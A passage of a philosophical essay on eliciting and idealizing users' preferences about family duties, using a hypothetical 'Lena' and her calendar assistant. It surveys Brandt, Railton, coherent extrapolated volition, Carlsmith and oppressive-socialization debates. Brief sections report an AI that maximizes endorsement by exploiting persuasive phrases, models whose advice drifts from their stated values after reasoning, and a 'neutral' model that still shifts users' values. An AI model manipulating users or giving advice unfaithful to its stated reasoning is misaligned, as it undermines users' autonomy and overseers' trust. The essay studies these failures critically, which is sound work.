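Reflection seems to help, but the study's design may exaggerate how much. Participants labeled the scenarios after the conversation, and several said that the system's guesses and alternatives had led them to revise what they meant by respect. The system may therefore have predicted their views better partly because it had helped to form them.

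Both studies ask people what should happen. "Respectful" is a standard of conduct, and the car question is explicitly about what the car should do. Neither study asks participants what they want for themselves or how they would like to be. The method would probably be good at learning what Lena counts as neglecting a parent, but she could explain that standard in detail without accepting that it binds her.

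*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets users write preferences under "See More" and "Avoid." While they scroll, the extension suggests new preferences (for instance, after they dislike a gaming video) and asks whether borderline videos fit the existing ones. It then plays and likes videos that match the user's preferences in the background, so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more of them.

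Fifteen people used Compass or a simpler version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. In the simpler version, they had to leave the feed to change anything. The eight people with Compass refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the seven in the comparison group made one refinement in total. Videos matching a "See More" preference made up 49.3 percent of what Compass users watched and 20.3 percent of what the comparison group watched. Compass users also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference wasn't significant in such a small study.

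Barua and colleagues define reflective preferences as those that emerge when people consider their goals, their values, and how they want a feed to shape their time. People using the buttons answer a simpler question, which is what they want to see. So most participants wrote down topics such as Minecraft, soccer history or New York restaurants, and few wrote anything about compulsive use. Of the three experiments, people in this one are under the least pressure to name a duty, but they also have little reason to mention one they resent.

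For Lena, its most useful feature is the timing. People forget settings pages (one participant in the comparison group forgot that the system existed). A short question when she is about to book the train would reach her while the duty was on her mind, but also while her guilt was strongest.

### Looking good, slogans and suggested answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. It particularly affects answers about duties, because admitting that you don't think you owe your father a visit sounds cold. Lena 3 may tell an assistant "I love our Sundays," especially if her family shares the account. The bias can also lead people to understate a duty. Among friends who admire independence, Lena 2 might call her visits a guilty habit because "I believe I ought to go" sounds old-fashioned. A designer therefore can't correct for the bias by discounting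 every dutiful answer a little.

Describing a situation may work better than naming a value. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important but endorsed it more strongly in a concrete scenario. The researchers thought the term was unfamiliar to them. Lena 2 might similarly rate "filial duty" as unimportant and still be certain that somebody should be there when her father comes home from the hospital. However, a vivid scenario can also arouse guilt, so Lena 3 might agree with it for the wrong reason.

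Slogans are easier to spot. We can't tell from "Family comes first" what Lena would do about a Sunday hike, but a follow-up question about an actual choice can draw out a more specific answer. In the American trial, people whose first messages sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. This suggests that the interview didn't alienate them, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had found anything deeper than their slogans.

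The hardest problem to notice is a model suggesting an answer and then recording it as the user's own. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation it is hard to separate what users would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. Compass shows how ordinary this is, since 18 of the 80 preferences in its main group came from prompts in the feed. This does little harm when the preferences are about cooking videos. But if an assistant asks Lena 4, "It sounds like you feel trapped by these visits?" and she says, "I suppose so," it records an unendorsed duty that she may not have felt a minute earlier.

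Telling a model to stay neutral may not prevent it from influencing people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked through dilemmas with a language model whose instructions named no values and told it not to advocate any, recommend an action or settle the matter. The conversations still shifted their value priorities toward personal concerns and away from values that regulate relations with other people. The shift was temporary, but an assistant's stored memories can outlast it. If Lena 2 talked about her Sundays for twenty minutes and the assistant stored her conclusion that evening, it could keep a view she no longer held by the weekend.

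It would help to save Lena's first answer before the model offers any interpretation, and to ask her again on another day. Both steps are easy, and the difference between the two answers would be informative.

### Three questions for Lena

Nobody has tested the following questions, but they are meant to avoid the problems above. They separate the feeling of obligation from Lena's judgment about it, and they leave out "want" and "ideally," which people can interpret in too many ways.

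1. "Suppose you missed a Sunday and your father had a lovely lunch with a neighbor. Would you still feel you had done something wrong?"
2. "Have you ever thought about whether you ought to visit every week? If so, what did you decide?"
3. "Suppose the guilt disappeared overnight, and nothing changed for your father. How often would you think it was worth going?"

| | Would she feel she had done wrong? | What did she decide? | How often without guilt? |
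|---|---|---|---|
| Lena 1 | No, only sorry to miss it | Never thought about it | Every week |
| Lena 2 | Yes | That she ought to | Most weeks |
| Lena 3 | Yes | That she doesn't have to | Perhaps once a month |
| Lena 4 | Yes | Never thought about it | Not sure |

The question about the neighbor is meant to detect felt obligation, since her father's lovely lunch would satisfy Lena's sympathy. It could miss Lena 2's obligation if she thinks her duty is only to make sure he doesn't eat alone. The neighbor has then done that for her, so she would answer no, even though she feels strongly bound on every ordinary Sunday. Someone who feels no obligation but is a little jealous of the neighbor could also answer yes.

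If the assistant asks Lena 4 whether she has thought about it, she can say that she hasn't, which a rating scale wouldn't let her do. But she may make up a decision on the spot because having no view sounds thoughtless. Even if she answers honestly, the question has started her thinking, so the assistant should treat whatever she says next as tentative. Lena 3's answer could mislead in a different way, because she may report a decision that she made at 25 and would make differently now that her father is 80.

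Asking Lena how often she would visit if her guilt disappeared gives a frequency to check her reported decision against. The question allows for partial endorsement, so Lena 3 can reject "every Sunday" and still think that once a month is worth it. But she has to imagine a state of mind she has never been in. Some of her guilt may be a response to how lonely her father sounds on the phone, and if she imagines that response away too, she will name too low a number. Lena 2 could name too high a number by assuming that conviction alone would get her onto the train in November.

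The answers may also conflict. Suppose Lena says that she decided long ago she ought to visit every week, and then that without the guilt it would be worth going about twice a year. Her first answer might just repeat a family rule, or she might have taken "worth going" to mean whether she enjoys the food. Averaging the two would give her a duty to visit every other week, which she has never believed in. The assistant would do better to read both answers back to her and ask which one sounds wrong.

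## Idealized preferences: which duties survive reflection

Lena has only a minute to reconsider when her answers are read back to her. She might answer differently if she had a month, all the relevant facts and nobody waiting for a reply. A person's idealized preferences are the ones she would have under such better conditions, and many philosophers think they are a better guide to what matters to her than her actual preferences. They could supply the verdict that Lena 4 has never reached and show whether Lena 3 would keep hers.

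### Repeating the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires and aversions by "cognitive psychotherapy", which needs no therapist. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at moments when they might make a difference. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, stresses that Brandt excluded the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values. So in this test Lena 3 can't ask a friend she admires to tell her that her guilt is silly.

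Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes four ways Brandt thought desires go wrong. Lena 3's dread of missing a Sunday could involve any of them.

- False belief: she thinks her father eats alone when she stays home, but he goes to a café with two old colleagues.
- Attitudes picked up from other people: she learned the dread from talk about her uncle, without seeing what a missed visit does to anyone.
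- An untypical example: her father once fell on the stairs on a Sunday when she wasn't there.
- Early deprivation: when she was six, her mother spent months in the hospital and hardly anyone came.

Lena 3 pictures the café on Friday evenings. She reminds herself that her father has fallen once in ten years, and that skipping lunch is different from abandoning him. If her dread fades as she does this, the dread was irrational.

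Lena 3's dread may not fade with reflection. Piper doubts that thinking about where a desire came from would usually extinguish it. Someone who grew up poor can trace her love of money to her childhood and still love it just as much, or even congratulate herself on how far she has come. Brandt knew that some attitudes learned very firmly at an early age might resist any amount of reflection, and he counted them as rational. By his test, the more thoroughly Lena 3's parents taught her the norm, the more likely her dread is to count as rational.

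Sennett rejects this because it also counts as rational the cravings of an alcoholic who knows exactly why he has lost his family and his job. He suggests three categories instead of two. Facts would weaken an irrational desire, create or strengthen a rational one, and make no difference to a nonrational one. This works better for Lena 3, whose guilt would probably count as nonrational, much as Watson thought. An assistant would then record that the facts don't settle the matter, and wouldn't mistake persistent guilt for approval.

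The exercise would help Lena 4 even if her feelings stayed the same, because she would have to look at the visits for the first time. But Brandt's test applies to her desires and aversions. She could consider every fact about her father, find that she still dreads missing a Sunday, and still not have decided whether she accepts the duty.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie isn't ill and may not be thirsty, so his own cravings are irrelevant.

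This matters for Lena 3 because an ideally informed Lena might feel no guilt. If we copied what that Lena would do, we would clear every Sunday. But if she were advising the real Lena, she would know that the real Lena would spend her first free Sunday checking her phone and feeling wretched. She might suggest going every other week until the guilt fades, or going this week because it has been a bad month. "Go to lunch" could be sound advice even to someone who rightly rejects the duty. An assistant that recorded only the advice, without the reason, would make the same mistake as one that recorded only her calendar.

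Lena 4's adviser might want Lena to start questioning the visits, or she might see that Lena would be happier if she never did. Railton offers the theory as an account of what is good for a person, so neither answer would tell us what Lena owes her father.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies idealization to a hypothetical superintelligent AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has followed his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would have chosen if he had known.

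Yudkowsky's full proposal is that an AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were," and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The same conditions can apply to one person. If Lena 3 knew more, she would know about the café. If she thought faster, she might see that her brother could take alternate Sundays.

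The wish to be a different sort of person has a larger effect on idealized preferences. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but actually because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less of it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Lena 3 wishes she were less prone to guilt, and without that guilt she may stop buying the ticket.

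Growing up further together means that the extrapolation includes other people, because nobody forms her values alone. Lena might finally talk to her father about Sundays. He might say that the lunches keep him going, or that he has been turning down the café every week for her sake.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wishes could easily come out in several ways. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Lena 3's volition may be quite close to her present view, since she already thinks she may stay home. Lena 4's probably has a lot of spread, and it may also be muddled if she would resent the lunch when she went and miss it when she didn't.

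Under the proposal, the AI leaves such cases pending instead of guessing when there is too much spread and muddle. Distant selves also have more power to stop something than to start it. Yudkowsky thinks friends should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running one another's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision.

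### The hopeful argument

These proposals suggest an argument that would be very convenient for a designer, though none of them specifically addresses unendorsed duties.

1. Duties that a person doesn't endorse rest on false belief, pressure or lack of thought.
2. Idealization removes all three.
3. So the duties that remain are ones she endorses.

Sometimes this works. If Lena 3 keeps going only because she thinks her father eats alone, learning about the café frees her, and she would thank whoever told her.

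The word "pressure" is ambiguous. If it means pressure from other people, such as a father who sulks, the first premise is false, because an internalized norm can move Lena 3 when nobody is pressuring her and she has thought carefully about the duty and has her facts right. If it includes her own guilt, the first premise is much more plausible, but the second becomes doubtful, because more information often doesn't reduce guilt. Rawls's theatergoer isn't missing any fact about the theater. The philosopher Richard Kraut imagined a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he seeks out a dull, exhausting job to punish himself. More vivid knowledge of the crimes might only make him want the job more.

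A designer could add a condition that removes guilt directly, as Yudkowsky's extrapolation might do for Lena 3. But if some of her guilt is a response to her father's loneliness, deleting it would remove one of her best sources of information about him.

The conclusion also has problems. Idealization can remove duties that a person does endorse. Lena 2, for example, may endorse the visits because she thinks her father eats alone, and learning about the café could end her commitment as easily as Lena 3's. Idealization can also preserve objectionable duties, including oppressive ones. For Lena 4, who hasn't examined her duty, it could show at most that she *would* endorse the visits if she were better informed, not that she endorses them now.

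### Debunking by origin

Full information includes where one's values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain how learning this can undermine those values. If you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, then found out that somebody had given you a pill designed to produce that belief, you would no longer have a good reason to hold it, though it could still be true by coincidence. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so those values lack justification.

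Dale and Saad show that evidence about a moral belief's origins can count against it even if values depend on our attitudes and not on any independent truth. They imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, and a theory on which moral truth is whatever survives fully informed reflection. If learning the evolutionary history of that belief would make the person drop it, then evidence for the history is evidence against the belief. Idealized preferences can be sensitive to origins for the same reason.

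Lena 3 may welcome this, since it seems to discredit the duty she learned in the back seat. But the liking for a morning in bed has an evolutionary history too. If such a history were enough to debunk a motive, idealization would remove both her reasons for going and her reasons for staying home.

Dale and Saad think arguments aimed at particular values are more plausible than ones aimed at all of them, but even a narrow argument can extend to values it wasn't aimed at. In their example, an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of human tribalism might go on to reject other beliefs with tribal roots, including warranted ones about the importance of friends and family. They recommend building AIs that change their values too little in response to such arguments rather than too much, because a mistaken change could make almost any powerful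 and otherwise safe AI dangerous, while a correct change wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. That reason doesn't fully apply to a calendar assistant, which can do real harm to Lena 3 by never changing anything.

The comparison with the pill also assumes there is a fact to be wrong about, such as where baobabs grow. If nothing beyond Lena's own attitudes makes the visits worthwhile for her, it isn't clear what fact her upbringing failed to track. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, notes that people would have become attached to a different hometown or family if they had grown up in it, but this hardly discredits the attachments they have.

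Still, the origin of a value sometimes matters to the person who holds it. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realized that she took it up to impress a friend. Lena 2 might react the same way to learning that her parents lied about her uncle, or she might not care. An assistant can't predict her reaction from the origin alone. It also needs to know whether she thinks a disreputable origin is a reason to give up a value.

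### The order of reflection

Even with the same facts, Lena 4 might reach different verdicts depending on the order in which she meets them. Suppose her attitude to the duty runs from 0 (she rejects it) to 1 (she endorses it), and starts at 0.5. She reads a memoir by a woman who broke with a demanding father, which pulls her toward 0. She also spends a week looking after her own father when he has the flu, which pulls her toward 1. If each experience moves her halfway to its own conclusion, then

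$$\text{memoir first: } 0.5 \to 0.25 \to 0.625$$

$$\text{flu first: } 0.5 \to 0.75 \to 0.375$$

Lena ends up leaning toward the duty in one order and against it in the other. A perfect probabilistic reasoner with a fixed view of how much each experience proves would reach the same conclusion in either order. Lena's conclusions might differ only because the latest experience is fresher in her mind, which more time could correct. But the memoir might also have taught her to hear her father's complaints as manipulation, so if she reads it before the week of flu, she will interpret that week differently. To decide which order is better, we would have to know whether the memoir made her more or less perceptive, and people who disagree about family duty will probably disagree about that too.

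### Choosing the ideal conditions

Carlsmith develops this worry into a general argument against the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, because she would value it after some process of idealization. He finds the view attractive, since it explains how people can be wrong about what to value without supposing that values exist "out there."

1. If a person's goals were written in one place in her mind, we could give her more information and check that the goals stayed the same. Carlsmith's example is Clippy, a robot whose program tells it to maximize paperclips.
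2. People aren't like Clippy. They have a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits that often conflict.
3. So idealization can't simply uncover values that were already there. On this view, its result is what makes something valuable for the person.
4. Some processes obviously shouldn't count, such as brainwashing. But we can't exclude them for failing to preserve her values, because the process was meant to tell us what those are.
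5. We could choose a process without consulting her attitudes, or by the attitudes she has now, or by the attitudes she would have once idealized. None of these picks out a single process.
6. So whoever chooses a process is already taking a view on what matters.

Giving a person full information is the best candidate for a way to idealize her preferences while ignoring her attitudes. But a being who knew everything would need a mind far larger than any human's. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. This "galaxy Joe" says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it isn't obvious that Carlsmith should believe him.

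Full information also leaves conflicts unresolved. If ordinary facts don't settle whether Lena should value time with her father over her own rest, a complete set of facts may not either. Theorists therefore add conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination, freedom from bias or calm. Carlsmith asks why people should reflect when calm rather than when emotional. Lena 3 has some reason to ask too, because when she is calm she forgets how her father sounds.

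Using her present attitudes to choose the process would respect her more, but she may also be torn about the process. Part of her wants to decide alone, and part of her thinks deciding without her father would be cowardly. Her present attitudes could also be mistaken. Some people would choose a process that locked in their current beliefs and never exposed them to anything new.

Using a person's idealized attitudes to choose the idealization process is circular, like using the best voting system to vote on which voting system is best. Requiring that the resulting person approve of the process doesn't help either, because someone brainwashed by a cult may be delighted with the brainwashing. Carlsmith gives a subtler case, a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she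 will think it opened her eyes.

Carlsmith considers two replies. Different idealization processes might converge on the same values, or we might tolerate some vagueness, as we do about who counts as bald. His plausible idealized selves agree on some things, since none of them wants to spend his life eating bricks. Lena's idealized selves might agree that she should go when her father is ill and that she shouldn't when she has a fever. They could still disagree about whether she should have lunch with him every week, which is the question her assistant needs to answer.

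Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisers, and that a person must choose which to listen to. If his ideal self resembled Voldemort, he could refuse to follow it. One reader added that people with settled values have more to lose by deferring to a poorly understood process than people who are unsure. By that reasoning, Lena 4 has more to gain from reflection than Lena 2, who could end up replacing a commitment she lives by with a view that depends on what she happened to read first.

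The argument is a much stronger objection to theories that *define* what is valuable by idealization than to the everyday use of better conditions to catch mistakes. We can tell Lena 3 about the café without a complete theory of ideal reflection.

### Preferences about preferences

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point in a form closer to what a designer could use. Theorists usually idealize preferences by imagining rational reflection with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues observe that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's preferences. Someone else might feel that her true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of her life, in which case calm reflection would be the wrong way to find them.

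They add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Carlsmith agrees and asks why a desire should win just because it is about another desire. Watson's regress objection starts from the same question. Frankfurt gave a disowned desire no weight, but the footnote suggests that its weight could instead be reduced by degrees.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the article, had worked on a method of this kind. His 2019 research agenda on synthesizing a person's preferences starts from partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in their heads. It gives each one a weight and uses meta-preferences to help adjust the weights and resolve conflicts. Armstrong aimed for an adequate summary of someone's values and didn't assume there is a single correct one.

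A much simplified version shows what this would mean for Lena 3. Say that her wish to avoid guilt favors lunch with a weight of 6, and her wish for a free day favors home with a weight of 4. She also disapproves of being moved by guilt, and her disapproval has a strength of 3. Subtracting it gives

$$w_{\text{guilt}} = 6 - 3 = 3 < 4$$

so she stays home. If her disapproval had a strength of only 1, guilt would keep a weight of 5 and she would go. This seems sensible for someone who mildly wishes she were less guilty. But nothing in the numbers explains why one unit of disapproval should cancel exactly one unit of guilt. At two for one, a strength of 1 would leave guilt and the free day tied at 4. Lena could have a preference about the exchange rate as well, and then that preference would need a weight.

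Lena 4 has no meta-preference about the duty, and the method treats this lack as permission to count her guilt in full. In this version, the guilt therefore keeps its weight of 6 and the method recommends lunch. A designer could avoid this by marking the weight as unreviewed, but would still have to decide what the method should recommend next Sunday.

### Judging the steps

*Legitimate Deliberation* (Demski, 2025) offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition that pays more attention to how people reach conclusions than to where they end up. It uses "endorsement" for a kind of trust. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it upon learning what it is. In symbols, for a claim $x$,

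$$P_{\text{Alice}}\big(x \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(x) = p\big) = p$$

If Alice learns that Bob thinks rain is 80 percent likely, she thinks so too. The same definition covers Bob's decisions and his judgments of how good something is.

Bob can also be Alice at another time. One principle of rationality holds that people should always trust their own future opinions. Demski considers this principle unrealistic, because people forget what they had for lunch, and get drunk or exhausted. Lena 4 might trust the Lena who has thought about Sundays for a month, and distrust the one who has just hung up on her father at eleven at night. This is useful because she can say whose judgment she would accept before anyone knows what it will be. But she hasn't yet endorsed the duty, because the Lena she trusts hasn't judged it yet.

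Demski warns against building an assistant to find whatever conclusion Lena would be most likely to adopt, because a system that maximizes endorsement will probably exploit some flaw in how people decide what to trust. For example, if Lena 4 accepts almost anything that begins "your mother would have wanted," the assistant could use that phrase to win her agreement, and a high adoption rate would show only that the phrase persuades her.

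Demski instead proposes *legitimacy* as the target, meaning the ideal that people aim at when they decide which reasoning to endorse. Manipulating someone is illegitimate, and so is taking control of the feedback that is supposed to correct you. Legitimate reasoning also tends to survive attempts to disprove it and to avoid aiming at a conclusion chosen in advance. Demski lists dozens of such features and expects that no simple theory will capture them all. Demski hopes that an AI with an approximate grasp of legitimacy would work with people to improve that grasp, so that errors shrink over time, but admits that missing even some forms of manipulation could be catastrophic.

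One reader replied that legitimacy is just a bundle of meta-preferences, and that people's notions of it conflict like the rest of their values. Lena's brother might think that talking the matter over with their father is the only honest way to decide, while Lena 3 might think that any conversation with him would involve pressure. Demski's account doesn't settle that dispute, but it does rule out the assistant's worst shortcuts, which people with very different views of family duty could agree to reject.

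### Looking back from later

A different reply avoids imagining an ideal self and waits for a real one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model a person's preferences as something that changes over time, partly because of the AI she uses. They write $\tau$ for everything that happens over a period and $\theta_T$ for her preferences at the end of it. An acceptable system must satisfy

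$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is her dissatisfaction when she looks back and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if she can see a readily available alternative that she would have preferred.

A system could cheat by changing what she wants until she is satisfied, so Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast it may shift her preferences compared with a baseline. They also require that factual errors affecting her preferences not be expected to grow. If the assistant won Lena 3's approval by letting her go on believing, wrongly, that her father eats alone, it would at least have failed to help her, and it would have broken this rule if it had strengthened the belief.

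The result depends heavily on when she looks back. In June, after three months of hiking, Lena 3 may be delighted with her free Sundays. Two years later, the week after her father's funeral, she may wish she had visited every week. Ten years after that, she may think she was right in June. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the evaluation is relative to a chosen time, and that choosing how to measure it involves substantive normative commitments. The choice of baseline raises the same difficulty. If the baseline is Lena's life without any assistant, then she visits every week, and a strict limit on influence protects the duty whether or not she endorses it. Kanwal and Tran concede that such a baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect some harm.

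This is a sketch of a framework, with no experiments. Its advantage over Brandt's and Railton's accounts is that the later Lena will eventually exist, so an assistant could ask her, though not this week.

### Simulated reflection

To get an answer this week, an assistant could have a language model reason as Lena would if she had more time and information. The model would list what she cares about, reason from that list, and report what she would conclude. This method relies on the conclusion staying faithful to the values on the list.

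Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested something close to this with a framework called VALDI. They assembled 4,941 situations in which people ask for advice. For each one, a model first stated which of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, its advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice twice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Two other models judged which values the advice promoted. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how well the advice matched the model's stated values in 500 situations that all four models answered. Random labels would score about 0.3.

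| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning widened the gap between stated values and advice in three of the models and narrowed it slightly in the fourth. The differences are small, and the judging models agreed with human annotators substantially but far from perfectly. The fourth model is also the newest, and much stronger models have appeared since, so this weakness may be going away. The study also compares models' advice with *their own* stated values, and a model might be better or worse at giving advice that matches Lena's.

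The pattern of losses is more worrying for her than the averages. GPT-4o often mentioned self-oriented values, such as stimulation and achievement, in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. It kept security and concern for people in general more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training models to give socially acceptable answers may be responsible, though they didn't test this. If the pattern held for family matters, a model thinking on Lena 3's behalf could note that she has rejected the duty and longs to go hiking, and still recommend the lunch. For Lena 4, it could write a page of thoughtful reflection and reach the same conclusion a polite stranger would have reached without it.

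Rakshit and colleagues also tried to fix the problem and found that correcting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it. For Lena 3, that would mean checking the plan the assistant is about to send against what she has told it, even if the reasoning above the plan looks careful.

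## Cases where endorsement misleads

Checking a plan against what Lena 3 has told her assistant makes sense if her judgment of the duty is a good guide. But a person may endorse a duty because she grew up with no other standard, or reject one because it interferes with her plans. Outsiders who try to correct these judgments are also biased.

### The deferential wife

In the 1973 essay *Servility and self-respect*, the philosopher Thomas Hill imagines a wife who organizes her whole life around her husband. She chooses clothes to suit his taste, lets him decide whom they have to dinner, and is glad to move to another city for his career, although it means leaving her friends. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She isn't afraid of him, believes that this is a woman's proper role, and is proud of how well she fills it.

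She endorses her duty to serve by Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's standards. More reflection may not help her, because the people who taught her to serve also taught her what a good wife is. This was Hyun's worry about indoctrination. Her endorsement therefore adds little to the evidence her feeling of obligation already provides.

John Stuart Mill noticed something similar in people who defended the traditional position of women. In *The Subjection of Women*, he complains that a deep-rooted feeling is "always throwing up fresh intrenchments of argument" to replace those that critics have broken through. If Lena 2's sense of duty works like this, every objection she answers will make her more confident, even if her answers are bad.

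Hill was puzzled because the wife seems to sacrifice only her own interests, so nobody else would have a right to complain. He argues that she misunderstands her moral standing, either not seeing that she has the same rights as her husband or giving those rights no weight. A wife who knew she could refuse to move, but moved because her husband's job mattered more that year, wouldn't be servile, even though her behavior would look the same to others.

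We could therefore ask Lena 2 what would be a good enough reason to stay home. If she mentions a friend's wedding or a week of exhaustion, she thinks that her own interests count and that the duty usually outweighs them. If she can think only of reasons that concern her father, such as not giving him her cold, she is more like the wife in Hill's example.

Paul Benson argued in 1991 that oppressive socialization can make people worse at noticing certain reasons. One of his examples is a capable student who puts enormous effort into her looks because she has learned to see her natural appearance as deficient. She reasons well about most things but has trouble appreciating why her worth doesn't depend on how she looks. In 2000, Natalie Stoljar went further, drawing on the sociologist Kristin Luker's research on women who took risks with contraception, partly because they had absorbed the idea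 that respectable women don't plan to have sex. Many had weighed the costs and benefits, so they would count as autonomous if autonomy depended only on how people reason. Stoljar thinks they weren't autonomous, because an oppressive norm had shaped their preferences.

Benson would ask whether Lena 2 can still appreciate the reasons for staying home. Stoljar would also ask whether "daughters visit their fathers" is an oppressive norm. Perhaps it is, if her family expects her to visit but forgives her brother for skipping his Wednesdays. But people disagree about family duty, so whoever applies Stoljar's test has to take a side.

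### Adaptive preferences and reasonable bargains

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to what she can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He contrasts the fox, who doesn't notice that his preference has changed, with someone who deliberately learns to want what he can have, as a Stoic might. One sign of an adjustment like the fox's is that it reverses when the option becomes available. If Lena's brother offered to take over her Sundays and she soon found that she loved hiking, her earlier indifference to it was probably adaptive.

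Martha Nussbaum describes harsher cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a woman in Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln for years. The men there earned more and could move up to better jobs, and she seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum thinks we can learn little from such acceptance about what people are owed. She judges their situation by a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and own property.

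But accepting a bad situation can be a sensible decision. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders are too quick to assume that people with few options can't think for themselves. Many such people have chosen to give up one thing they value to protect another. The philosopher Uma Narayan gives the example of women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who found the veil uncomfortable and restrictive but valued the respectability it gave them.

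Suppose that the wife in Hill's example has no income and would lose her children if she left. She might think the norm is nonsense and still judge that obeying it is her best choice. If someone asks whether she stands behind her decision, she can sincerely say yes, but she is endorsing the decision, not the norm. An observer who concluded that she was brainwashed would be wrong and insulting. If he then intervened, perhaps by telling her husband that she wanted to leave, she could lose her children. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) also objects to treating such women as mere products of their circumstances. It rejects two arguments for absolving them of responsibility, and argues that circumstances can sometimes justify what they do, when others can fairly interpret it as a protest against an attempt to degrade them.

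Khader doesn't think outsiders should accept every such preference. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is bad for a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed under bad conditions, and that the person might well give up if conditions improved and they thought it over. The last part of the definition suggests that improving the conditions is a respectful way to find out whether a preference is adaptive. For example, would the wife still move for his job if she had her own bank account and a secure right to see her children? The definition also requires a view of what flourishing is, and Khader hopes that people from different cultures can work one out together.

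### Huckleberry Finn

The wife's duty mainly burdens her. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses a boy whose sense of duty threatens someone else. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has helped Jim, who is escaping from slavery, most of the way to freedom on a raft when his conscience begins to bother him. Huck grew up in rural Missouri, where people treat slaves as ordinary property, and he has never thought to question this. Because Jim's owner has done him no harm, Huck decides that he has wronged her, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. As Huck leaves, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, Huck tells them the man is white. He believes he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

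Bennett stresses that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck thinks about what he owes Jim's owner, and about the owner of Jim's children, since Jim plans to steal the children if he can't buy them. Huck has only a feeling against turning him in. He doesn't consider the claims of friendship, and Bennett suspects that promises to slaves don't count in Huck's morality. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply, says that on Bennett's view sympathy's victory may be good, but it is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

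Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck is more rational than that. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that his reluctance responds to a good reason that he can't put into words. On the raft he has listened to Jim's hopes and fears, which are much like his own, and has come to see Jim as a person without ever drawing that conclusion. He therefore deserves moral credit for acting against his own judgment. Arpaly's less dramatic example is Emily, who is convinced that she should get a doctorate in chemistry but feels restless and sad in the program and eventually quits. Her restlessness may have been a response to many small signs that chemistry didn't suit her, even if she thinks she was weak.

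Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that the end of the novel is hard to reconcile with either reading. Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue from a locked cabin into an elaborate game with rats and snakes, and Huck goes along with it. If Huck had come to see Jim as a person, he should have objected more. That is a fair point about Huck, but it doesn't affect Emily's case, which is closer to those an assistant will meet.

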